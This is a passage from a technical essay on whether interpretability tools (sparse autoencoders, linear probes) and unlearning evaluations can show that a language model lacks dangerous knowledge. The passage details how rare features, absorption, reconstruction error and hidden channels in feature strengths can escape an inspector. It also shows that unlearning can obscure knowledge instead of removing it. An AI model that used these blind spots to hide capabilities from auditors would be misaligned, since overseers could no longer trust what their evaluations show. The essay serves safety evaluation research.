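times as many features and 83 times as much data, which comes to $83^2$, or about 7,000 times the compute. This is for one layer of one model, and it assumes that the share of dead features stays at 65%. If that share kept rising, as it did over the three runs, the cost would be higher. Templeton's team expected better training methods to reduce it.

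Image models show a similar weakness with rare concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched dictionary entries to concepts that people had marked in pictures. One rare concept was purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved with its matched entry showed them.

### Dangerous knowledge and dark matter

Detailed instructions for making weapons are rare in ordinary text because few people write them, and publishers and developers have reasons to remove them. A model can still learn from rare text. If its training data contain ten trillion tokens, a concept that occurs once per billion tokens appears 10,000 times.

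The general subject is much more common than its details. A novice may need to know why a particular step failed, and that knowledge could be thousands of times rarer than the subject as a whole. An inspector might therefore find a broad feature, like the one for bioweapons in Claude 3 Sonnet, but miss the specific knowledge that the model is claimed to lack.

In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah estimated how many features a dictionary of about 13 million might be missing. The dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the model could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. Assuming at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, Olah inferred that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found, and probably more. On Templeton's assumptions, finding a hundred times as many features would take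 10,000 times the compute.

Olah called these rare features the "dark matter" of interpretability. They might make up the vast majority of a network's features and yet be impossible to extract without a far more efficient method. (Other researchers use the same phrase for something different, the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained.) Olah also suggested that some rare features might just record memorised passages. However, the coffee-shop argument assumes that each place has its own feature, and the model may not work that way.

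Templeton and colleagues point out that a model can represent a rare concept by combining common features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" together identify New York City. The model may represent some of the missing boroughs this way, in which case the dictionary describes the model better than the 60% figure suggests. This does little to support a claim of absence, because an inspector who reads one entry at a time would see only the common features.

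### Splitting and absorption

So far the difficulty has been finding enough of the features. But researchers also disagree about whether there is one correct list to find.

Templeton's smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting. Splitting doesn't necessarily leave anything out, since the eleven narrower features may cover everything the broad one did. Larger dictionaries also contain features with no counterpart in the smallest one, such as a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco ones.

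In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether enlarging an SAE's dictionary eventually produces a canonical list, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of features that cannot be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They then copied features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some, including one for the phrase "make sure", resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary, and adding them generally improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, which showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Others mostly duplicated existing features and worked better as replacements than as additions.

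To see whether the larger dictionaries contained compounds, Leask's team trained a second SAE to rebuild the 49,152 directions of one dictionary from only 2,304 entries, using about four per direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts such as science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with E. These entries explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, and a model may well store facts about Einstein that it doesn't store about other famous German scientists. Still, the experiment makes it hard to treat each entry of a large dictionary as a basic unit, and the team concluded that no single size would provide a canonical list.

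Splitting can also make a feature unreliable. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature in Google's Gemma-2-2B that appeared to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could name that word's first letter. A separate feature for "short" was active instead and carried the first-letter information. Switching off this feature badly damaged the model's ability to name the letter, but switching off everything in it except the "starts with S" component had no significant effect.

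Chanin's team calls this feature absorption. It happens when one concept always comes with another, as "short" always comes with an initial S, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active entry than for two. They proved that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple case, and they found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger or sparser dictionaries, so enlarging a dictionary to catch rare features could make absorption worse.

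Suppose a model knows a certain compound is a nerve agent. Absorption could leave the "nerve agent" feature inactive on that compound, with the compound's own feature representing that fact instead. That feature's label might give only the compound's name, so an inspector could mistake it for ordinary chemistry. To catch such cases, an evaluator would have to check that a feature is active whenever its concept is present, which requires many examples of the concept. Anthropic tried this by having a model sort 160,000 short passages by their relevance to a concept. This worked for three of the four concepts they chose, but they found too few passages about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature, and examples involving nerve agents would presumably be harder to find.

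### Different runs, different lists

An SAE's training starts from random numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, the setting that determines those starting numbers. They paired each feature in one dictionary with its best counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both gave the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

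Two dictionaries of 32,768 entries for Pythia-160M, a small research model, shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. That makes roughly 100,000 features found only once, about three times as many as a single dictionary holds. An evaluator who trained a tenth SAE would probably find thousands more.

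Many of these unshared features had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A single training run can therefore miss real, readable features, and Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than an exhaustive list of what the model uses. An incomplete dictionary is enough for some purposes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes finding transcripts of worrying behaviour and then looking at which features were active in them. The researchers learn something from the features they see, even if others are missing, but a claim that the model lacks a capability could be wrong because of a feature the dictionary missed.

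The disagreement between runs may be less serious than these figures suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because Gerasimov's team compared only decoder directions and used smaller dictionaries. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%. Training on more data reduced the share of these unstable features at first, but it was still about 8% after ten billion tokens.

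Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features tended to respond to capital letters, punctuation and fragments of words, and that removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. The individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space, so the SAEs seem to have divided one region in different ways. If so, a dictionary that lacks a particular feature may still contain its information.

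But an inspector reads labels, and in such a region the labels depend on the seed. The finding that unstable features matter little is also an average over ordinary text, which a rare skill would barely affect. Even the unstable features were active on about one token in 550, so the experiment provides little evidence about knowledge that appears once in a billion tokens. Gerasimov's team did build a more stable dictionary by pooling features from several SAEs and keeping those that reappeared most often, with no apparent loss in reconstruction. But an evaluator looking for rare dangers may be wrong to discard features that appear in only one SAE.

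### The case for one true list

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data are certain to produce nearly the same dictionary, apart from the order and sign of its entries. Mathematical guarantees of this require strict conditions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a result that a TopK SAE's features are unique if it reconstructs every activation perfectly with exactly the permitted number of entries. SAEs for language models don't reconstruct activations perfectly, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

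Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that more data wouldn't change the features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features in one Gemma-2-2B dictionary strictly matched those in the reference. With 50 million, 29% did. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the dictionaries eventually agree as data increase, but the proof assumes that the best solution is unique, which is disputed.

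*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that there is one true list of features and that SAEs recover it in order, starting with the most common. It assumes that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed set, and that these features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these assumptions, no dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ features at a time, and any dictionary with fewer entries than the true list must sometimes use at least $2K$. The paper compares this to coining a single word for a tree beside a pavement, which saves effort until someone has to describe a tree on its own.

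They also prove that an SAE with $m$ entries, if it is close enough to optimal, recovers feature $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, $T(m)$ is the sum of these shares for all features beyond the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and the SAE recovers rarer features.

If this is right, features in a small dictionary should survive in larger ones. Peng's team tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 entries had matches in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew, then came back when it grew further. In the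 example the team examined most closely, the feature no longer disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more entries at once, so splitting may partly result from too strict a limit on active features.

This is good evidence that common features are more stable than earlier work suggested, at least in embedding models. It is less helpful for rare ones. If frequencies fall as a power law, so that the $i$-th most common feature has frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, the theorem guarantees recovery of a number of features proportional to $m^{1-1/\alpha}$, where $m$ is the number of entries. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and a billion entries, that is about a thousand features, ignoring the constant. In simulations the SAEs recovered a much larger fraction than the theorem guarantees, so the number actually recovered is probably far higher. But even on this optimistic theory, the rarest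 features are recovered last, and an evaluator couldn't tell how many were still missing without knowing the total number of true features.

### Training on a narrow domain

If SAEs learn common concepts first, researchers can try training them on text where the concepts they care about are common. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on medical text alone, using about 195,000 examples containing 50 million tokens. On this text, their SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs of the same size. They also had more specific features, such as one for infectious mononucleosis. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature needed for a domain.

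Training the dictionary on specialist text could greatly reduce the compute needed. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens of general text but once in a million tokens of specialist text, the frequency rule implies that a dictionary trained on the specialist text would need about a million live features instead of a billion. By the same compute calculation as before, training it would take about a millionth of the compute. This assumes that the number of features needed depends on the concept's frequency in the SAE's training data. Templeton and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of that frequency from the effect of the concept's frequency in the model's own training data, because the two mixtures were very similar. The medical results suggest that the SAE's data matter a good deal.

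These results don't establish that the medical dictionaries are complete. Explaining more variance is weak evidence of that, as Korznikov showed with artificial data. A more direct test would be like the one with the London boroughs, but with diseases or drugs that the model can describe. About 94% of the examples were questions from one collection of medical entrance exams, so a condition that examiners never ask about might have no feature. The dictionaries may also be unstable, since they were trained on 50 million tokens, and with that amount Ghosh and colleagues could match only 29% of features in a general dictionary. A narrower subject may need less data, but someone would have to train several SAEs and compare them to find out.

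To check a claim about weapons, an evaluator would have to collect specialist and probably sensitive text, and would still miss anything the model knows that the text leaves out. The evaluator also has to choose the domain beforehand, and so gives up the hope that a complete list would reveal dangers nobody had thought to look for.

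## Measuring what the reconstruction leaves out

Searching a dictionary for known concepts can only reveal gaps that somebody thought to look for. The reconstruction error measures how much the SAE has missed, even if nobody knows what is missing. This unexplained variance is the other kind of dark matter, separate from the features too rare to extract. If it were very small, one might hope it left little room for a dangerous capability.

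### A floor under the error

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a late layer of OpenAI's GPT-4. The largest had 16 million entries, of which only 7% were dead, and learned from 40 billion tokens. For an SAE with $n$ entries, $k$ of them active at once, they fitted this formula to the share of variance left unexplained:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} + e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}.$$

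With 32 active entries, it becomes

$$L(n,32) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20.$$

The left-hand term is a power law that shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the right-hand term doesn't depend on the dictionary's size. According to the formula, an SAE with 16 million entries leaves about 30% of the variance unexplained and one with a billion entries leaves about 25%, but no dictionary, however large, leaves less than 20%. Allowing 128 active entries lowers this minimum only to about 18%.

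Gao and colleagues at first saw no clear reason to include a floor, but it made the formula fit much better. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or noise that a few dictionary entries can't describe. A theorem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) shows how this could happen. If part of an activation varies equally in all $d$ dimensions, a code that keeps only the $K$ largest entries captures at most about $K \ln d / d$ of it. With 60 active entries and 4,000 dimensions, the limit is around 12%. The theorem assumes a dictionary whose directions are all at right angles, unlike an SAE's, so it doesn't explain the exact height of the floor in GPT-4.

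The floor is extrapolated from trained SAEs, and other dictionaries could in principle get below it. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active entry, by having an entry for each possible activation. Such a dictionary would reveal nothing about how the model works, so even zero reconstruction error would not show that anyone understood the model.

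They also ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the original activation. It then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. On a more common measure, the same SAE scored 98.2%. That measure compares the damage done by the SAE with the damage done by setting the whole activation to zero:

$$\frac{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{loss with the SAE}}{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{normal loss}}.$$

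Setting the activation to zero ruins the model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. If the normal loss were 2.0 and the loss with zeros were 12.0, a reconstruction that scored 98.2% would give a loss of 2.18. Developers of large models use enormous amounts of computing power to achieve improvements as small as that 0.18 difference.

### Newer tools

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Some of the SAEs' dictionaries have a million entries. The collection also includes transcoders, which reproduce a computation instead of an activation. A transcoder takes the input to a layer's block of neurons and predicts the block's output from a few active dictionary entries.

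Some of these transcoders have a skip connection, a linear map from input to output, so the dictionary only has to account for the rest of the computation. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections reduced the unexplained variance at a given sparsity. But part of this reduction doesn't help show that a capability is absent, because the linear map has no labelled entries, and whatever passes through it is missing from the list that an inspector reads.

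Reported figures for variance explained can also be misleading. Many models produce enormous values in a few entries of some activations, and Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can put most of a layer's variance along a single direction. If $w$ is that direction's share of the variance, the total unexplained share is

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{direction}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

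SAEs rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the total unexplained fraction of variance is close to $(1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is about 99.9%. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for this model explained 99.96% of the variance but left unexplained 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models they tested, SAEs with 64 active entries left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

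The same problem affects some published dictionaries. For Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically 2.1 times the overall unexplained share. The two were nearly equal for the first Gemma Scope and for OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. OpenAI's method largely removes the problem by rescaling every activation to the same length before training, so the problem probably doesn't affect the floor that Gao's team found in GPT-4.

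Delisle and Tan also tried removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. This cut the remaining error by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. Better methods are reducing the error, but a substantial part remains.

### Splitting the error into parts

Engels and colleagues tried to find out what the error consists of. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They excluded the start of each text, where SAEs do unusually well, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted their predictions to 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

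They began with the size of the error. A probe, here a weighted sum of the activation's entries, tried to predict the squared length of the error:

$$a \cdot x \approx \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2.$$

Across SAEs, layers and models, these probes accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in error size (an $R^2$ of 0.70 to 0.95). The activation therefore contains a good deal of information about how large the SAE's error will be.

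Next they looked for a matrix $B$ that predicts the error vector, including its direction:

$$Bx \approx x - \hat{x}.$$

This was harder, with an $R^2$ between 15% and 72%. The prediction was worse for larger dictionaries and for SAEs with more active entries.

A linear map can predict what an SAE gets wrong. In the earlier example of an activation with four numbers, the reconstruction lost the whole fourth coordinate, so a matrix that copies that coordinate and sets the others to zero would predict the error exactly. A feature missing from the dictionary leaves this kind of error if its direction overlaps little with the directions the SAE has learned.

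Engels and colleagues also considered whether the matrix was only correcting the length of the reconstructions, which were about 10% too short. If so, its predictions would have pointed in nearly the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

Subtracting the prediction leaves the nonlinear error, $x - \hat{x} - Bx$. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, this made up a nearly constant share of the total variance as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active entries stayed the same. In other layers it seemed to fall somewhat, although there were too few SAEs to be sure. The predictable part shrank as the dictionary grew, but when the team extrapolated the curves, it did not vanish. They therefore divided the unexplained variance into three parts:

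| Part | Can a linear map predict it? | Would a large enough dictionary remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Yes | Yes |
| Linear error | Yes | No |
| Nonlinear error | No | No |

The right-hand column assumes that the trends continue for dictionaries larger than any in the study.

### What the nonlinear part might be

Several tests suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features than the linear part. One relies on the fact that a linear probe should be able to predict the squared length of a sum of features. Suppose the feature directions $y_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles, and each feature is either off or on at a fixed strength $s_i$. The squared length of the activation is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the active features. The probe $a = \sum_i s_i y_i$ gives exactly this sum, because each active feature contributes $s_i \times s_i$. Real features don't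 fit these assumptions exactly, but linear probes still predicted the squared length of whole activations almost perfectly. They did noticeably worse on the nonlinear part than on the linear part.

The team also trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error. The two parts were about the same size, so the comparison was fair. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear part, and the nonlinear SAE's features were slightly harder to interpret. In another test, a better method of choosing the active entries and their strengths reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

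Engels and colleagues suspect that the SAE itself introduces much of the nonlinear error, through small errors in the strengths and directions of features it has already learned. To check this, they used an SAE's reconstructions, whose features were all known, in place of real activations, and added noise to imitate these errors. Their estimate of the introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the amount of noise they added. But the method failed on artificial activations built from random directions, so it may depend on how real features are arranged.

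If the hypothesis is right, the nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE itself. That would weaken the serious worry that models keep a fixed part of every activation in a form no dictionary can read, and that a dangerous skill could depend on that part. But the evidence isn't strong enough to rule out that possibility. The difference between 59% and 54% is small, and an SAE can explain 41% of the nonlinear error, so the error has some structure, though the original SAE may have introduced it.

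The linear part is a more obvious place to look for missing knowledge. The matrix $B$ can predict this part of the error without identifying any of the features in it. O'Neill and colleagues found that their medical SAEs left a smaller and more purely nonlinear error than general-purpose ones, which is part of their case that a dictionary can cover a whole domain. This suggests that the medical SAEs had learned most of the common features in their training text, but it is weak evidence about rare features, which hardly affect any of these measurements.

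### Why a small average error is weak evidence

Suppose a feature appears on one token in 100 million. When it is active, it adds an amount equal to 10% of the average variance. Its contribution to the average is

$$0.1 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000},$$

or one billionth. An SAE that missed this feature and got everything else right would explain 99.9999999% of the variance. Even an SAE that explained 99% could be missing ten million features of this kind.

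An evaluator would probably not see the effect of such a feature in a standard test. A sample of 247,000 activations has about a 0.25% chance of including a token on which the feature is active. McDougall and colleagues measured their SAEs on about 2.1 million tokens (2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens), and a sample of that size would have about a 2% chance.

Measuring the error on text about the dangerous subject would help. If the feature were active on one token in ten of that text, missing it would add one percentage point to the unexplained variance. That is ten million times as much as before, but it could still be hard to notice when the SAE already leaves 20% or more unexplained. The evaluator would do better to look at the error on individual tokens, especially those where the model has to use the dangerous knowledge.

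Variance is also a poor measure of importance. A later layer can read a weak signal and amplify it, while a strong signal may be irrelevant to the task. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example from models trained on records of chess games, where researchers know the position of every piece and can check whether a dictionary represents it. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 for covering properties of the board, while linear probes scored 0.98. The information was in the activations, but often no dictionary entry represented it. In the same experiments on board-game models, dictionaries with 8,192 entries represented the board better than those with 4,096, but the usual measures, which don't check for known properties, did not distinguish them.

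A large unexplained share doesn't show that a model has a hidden capability either, because the missing variance could be noise or ordinary features that the SAE reconstructed poorly. The total error is useful for comparing dictionaries of the same activations, but it can't be used to bound what the model can do.

### How the error affects behaviour

A more direct approach is to replace the model's activations with their reconstructions and see how the model's predictions change. Researchers who did this with GPT-2 found that the predictions changed about two to four and a half times as much as when they moved each activation the same distance in a random direction. This suggested that SAEs were systematically losing something important to the model's predictions.

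Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but argued that random directions were a poor comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction consists mostly of directions the model rarely uses. They instead moved the original activation along the difference between two real activations, or between two artificial ones with matching statistics. The effect was then generally close to that of the SAE error, nearly the same in layer 6 but less close in some other layers.

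This is good evidence that SAE errors are not unusually damaging for their size. But they can still do harm, because moving an activation along the difference between two real ones also disrupts the model. Engels and colleagues found that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error both worsened predictions roughly in proportion to their size. So even if the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear error, that error still matters if the reconstruction is meant to behave like the original.

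Errors of similar size can still have different effects depending on where they occur. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs for the residual stream damaged predictions more than SAEs for the outputs of single parts of a layer, although both left roughly the same share of variance unexplained. Errors in the residual stream may do more harm because they affect the combined output of all the earlier layers.

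SAEs that explain less variance can even preserve a model's behaviour better. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs that first remove the part of each layer's activation that a linear map can predict, then learn a dictionary for the rest. In Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones, but the model made better predictions with them when the researchers replaced several layers at once.

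An inspector who knows which features are active may also be missing something about how they work together. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports an attempt to build artificial activations from SAE features. Real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on the model's output. The artificial ones lacked these plateaus, even after the researchers matched some of the statistics and geometry of real activations.

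All of these experiments average over ordinary text, so they provide little evidence about a skill the model rarely uses. An SAE could destroy that skill while preserving average predictions very well, or leave the skill intact while damaging those predictions badly.

### Running only the understood part

One suggestion from online discussion is to delete the unexplained part of the model. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the remaining 0.1%, where a dangerous circuit might be. They would not need to know what the omitted part contained, because they would deploy the reconstructed model instead of the original, and the claim that it lacks the dangerous capability would apply to the reconstruction.

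The obvious problem is that the reconstruction makes the model perform worse. With it, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with only 10% of its training compute, even though Gao and colleagues had replaced the activations of just one layer. The later layers kept their original weights and could supply knowledge that the reconstruction had lost. To rule this out, a developer would have to replace those layers as well, and the errors would probably build up. Decomposing the weights has so far caused a similar loss in performance, as Bushnaq and colleagues found with their small language model.

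One reply in the same discussion was that the reconstruction may still contain things nobody understands. An inspector reads a label such as "solvents", which may not be quite right, while the later layers receive an exact number for how active that feature is. Suppose 60 features are active on a token and the later layers can distinguish 16 levels of strength for each. The strengths alone could then carry 240 bits, about as much as 30 characters of plain text. This could happen even if an ordinary model's training doesn't encourage hiding information, because SAE training rewards any use of the strengths that improves the reconstruction, whether or not it fits the labels.

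*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso on artificial data, in which some encoders reconstructed activations well without recovering the true features. These encoders used overlaps between feature directions to pass information through dictionary entries that did not represent it.

Gao and colleagues tried a stricter version of the proposal on GPT-2. They replaced each feature's actual strength with the strength its explanation predicted, rebuilt the activation from these predictions and ran the model, so any information missing from the explanations was lost. The result was better than explaining only pairs of neighbouring tokens, a very low standard for a language model. Their automatic explanations could describe only simple patterns of tokens, and more detailed ones would presumably give a better result. This is a fairer test of how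 much of a model people understand than running the SAE with its exact strengths.

A developer might accept a large loss of performance in a model meant for a narrow use. A medical assistant, for example, could run through a dictionary trained only on medical text, which might preserve the abilities it needs and lose many others. A useful test would check whether the lost abilities included dangerous ones, and whether a little fine-tuning restored them. But deleting the reconstruction error would not remove a dangerous ability made of harmless parts, because a good dictionary would rebuild those parts.

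## Searching the model for one named capability

An evaluator can search a model for one capability without listing or understanding everything else in it. For example, to test the claim that a model cannot help a novice diagnose a failed synthesis, the evaluator can collect texts that call on this ability, record the model's activations on them, and look for a signal in the activations that distinguishes these texts from others.

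### Training and testing a probe

A linear probe gives each activation $x$ a score,

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where training sets $w$ and $b$. Success on the training examples means little. If an activation has 4,000 entries, a linear probe can usually separate 4,000 examples perfectly, however someone labels them. The evaluator therefore tests the probe on new examples from the same source, and then on shifted data, which come from other sources or have a different style. The shifted data matter more, because examples from one source often share accidents of wording that a probe can learn instead of the property.

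In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed this procedure to compare how well probes and SAEs detect harmful intent in users' requests. Their harmful examples came from one public collection and their harmless ones from another. SAE features revealed that only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have sorted the examples by their question marks. The team evened out the formatting, added jailbreaks (wording meant to trick a model into complying) to some harmful requests, and turned others into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the request. The collections, jailbreaks and harmless tasks were all different in the shifted test set.

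The plain probe scored above 0.999 on the shifted data. This score is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. No single SAE feature could properly fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse on the shifted data. Training the SAE further on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap.

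One reason is that the SAE's reconstruction had lost relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activation, its score fell by less than 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on the shifted data. An evaluator who tested only on data like the training data would hardly have noticed the loss.

Other comparisons have gone the same way. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) found that adding SAE-based probes to a set of ordinary ones gave no consistent improvement. But Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect SAE might lose such comparisons, because a probe that uses only a few features has an advantage only if the property is a simple combination of a few concepts, and harmful intent may not be. That seems right, so the result is weak evidence about whether an SAE's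 dictionary of features is complete. It is still a good reason to start with an ordinary probe when the target has a name and labelled examples exist.

The last step is to intervene. The evaluator removes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction,

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and checks whether the model gets worse at the task in question while doing other tasks as before. This can go wrong because the best direction for reading a concept may not be the one the model uses. Suppose a concept has strength $c$, and some unrelated variation $n$ affects two entries of the activation equally, so that $x = (c + n,\ n)$. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives exactly $c$, so training would choose $w = (1, -1)$. Removing that direction leaves $(c/2 + n,\ c/2 + n)$. A later layer that reads only the first entry still receives half the signal,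 and the evaluator would underestimate how much the model depends on it.

Subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it gives the direction $(1, 0)$, and removing that direction removes $c$ completely. A commenter on the DeepMind results described a similar pattern in earlier experiments, where probes classified well but their directions were useless for changing the model's behaviour, while the difference between averages worked for both classification and changing behaviour.

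### Hits and misses

A probe that works on shifted data shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the model can use it. A probe trained to separate texts about nerve agents from texts about baking will probably succeed on almost any language model, even one that has learned the vocabulary but no chemistry, because the words in the text are enough to identify the topic.

Better examples would differ only in the knowledge being tested. An evaluator might write two accounts of the same failed reaction, similar in length and wording, one with the right diagnosis and one with a plausible wrong one. A probe can separate many such pairs only if the model's activations reflect which diagnosis is right, or if the probe has learned some chemistry from the labels. Testing the probe on reactions unlike those in training would help distinguish these two explanations. Even if the model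 can recognise a correct diagnosis, it may not be able to produce one, which is harder.

A miss has more possible explanations than a hit. The evaluator may have looked at the wrong layer or the wrong token. The examples may not have required the ability. The model may store the information in a form that no weighted sum can read, or spread it over many steps of written reasoning. A miss therefore covers only the places and forms that the evaluator tried, and a readable signal in any one other place would be enough for a hit.

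To learn how strongly a probe's failure to find a capability suggests that the model lacks it, the evaluator would want to run the same probe on a model that certainly has the capability and on one that certainly lacks it. Models that have it are easy to find. The closest available substitute for a model that lacks it is one from which somebody has deliberately removed the knowledge.

### Models made to forget

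In 2024 researchers released WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless knowledge that serves as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With it came RMU, a method for making a trained model forget. RMU adjusts some of the weights to reduce

$$L = \lVert h(x_f) - r \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2,$$

averaged over many texts. Here $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $h_0$ is the same activation in the original model, $x_f$ is a text to forget, $x_r$ is an ordinary text, $r$ is a fixed random vector and $\alpha$ is a weight. The left-hand term pushes activations on dangerous text towards something meaningless, and the right-hand term keeps the others where they were.

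Scores on the biology questions fell to near chance. RMU's developers also trained linear probes on the treated models, and these did little better than chance at identifying the right answers, so the knowledge appeared to be gone by both measures.

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) describes treating models with RMU and another method, then training them further on ordinary web text. Their biology scores returned to about the original level, in most cases within 100 steps. A hundred steps on general web pages can hardly teach a model virology, so most of the knowledge must have survived in the weights. The paper concludes that such methods teach the model a filter. The probes' failure to find the knowledge was therefore probably a false negative. Judging by the formula, this may be because RMU scrambles the activations that a probe reads without necessarily changing the weights that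 hold the facts.

Even retraining can give a misleading answer if the evaluator relies on one version of it or one kind of test. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) reports these results for Zephyr, a model with seven billion parameters:

| Stage | Multiple-choice accuracy | Score for free-text answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52% | 5.9 |
| After RMU | 31% | 1.9 |
| After retraining | 48% | 2.2 |
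| After a modified form of retraining | 40% | 4.8 |

The retraining text did not contain the answers to the multiple-choice questions. After the first form of retraining, the model recovered most of its multiple-choice score, but when it had to answer in free text, it usually repeated a single token. Someone who tried only that form of retraining and graded only the free-text answers would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

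A model's score can also rise after retraining when it had no hidden knowledge to recover. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports retraining attacks on treated versions of four models. Sixteen of these versions regained more than five percentage points, and Zephyr treated with RMU regained 28, starting from near chance. But in one case, retraining had partly repaired a model broken by the treatment rather than restored the targeted knowledge. A rising score is therefore better evidence of hidden knowledge if scores on unrelated subjects stay level.

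### Models that never learned

A developer can also leave the knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on the unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biology-related words, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. In a less strict version, they used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' general abilities.

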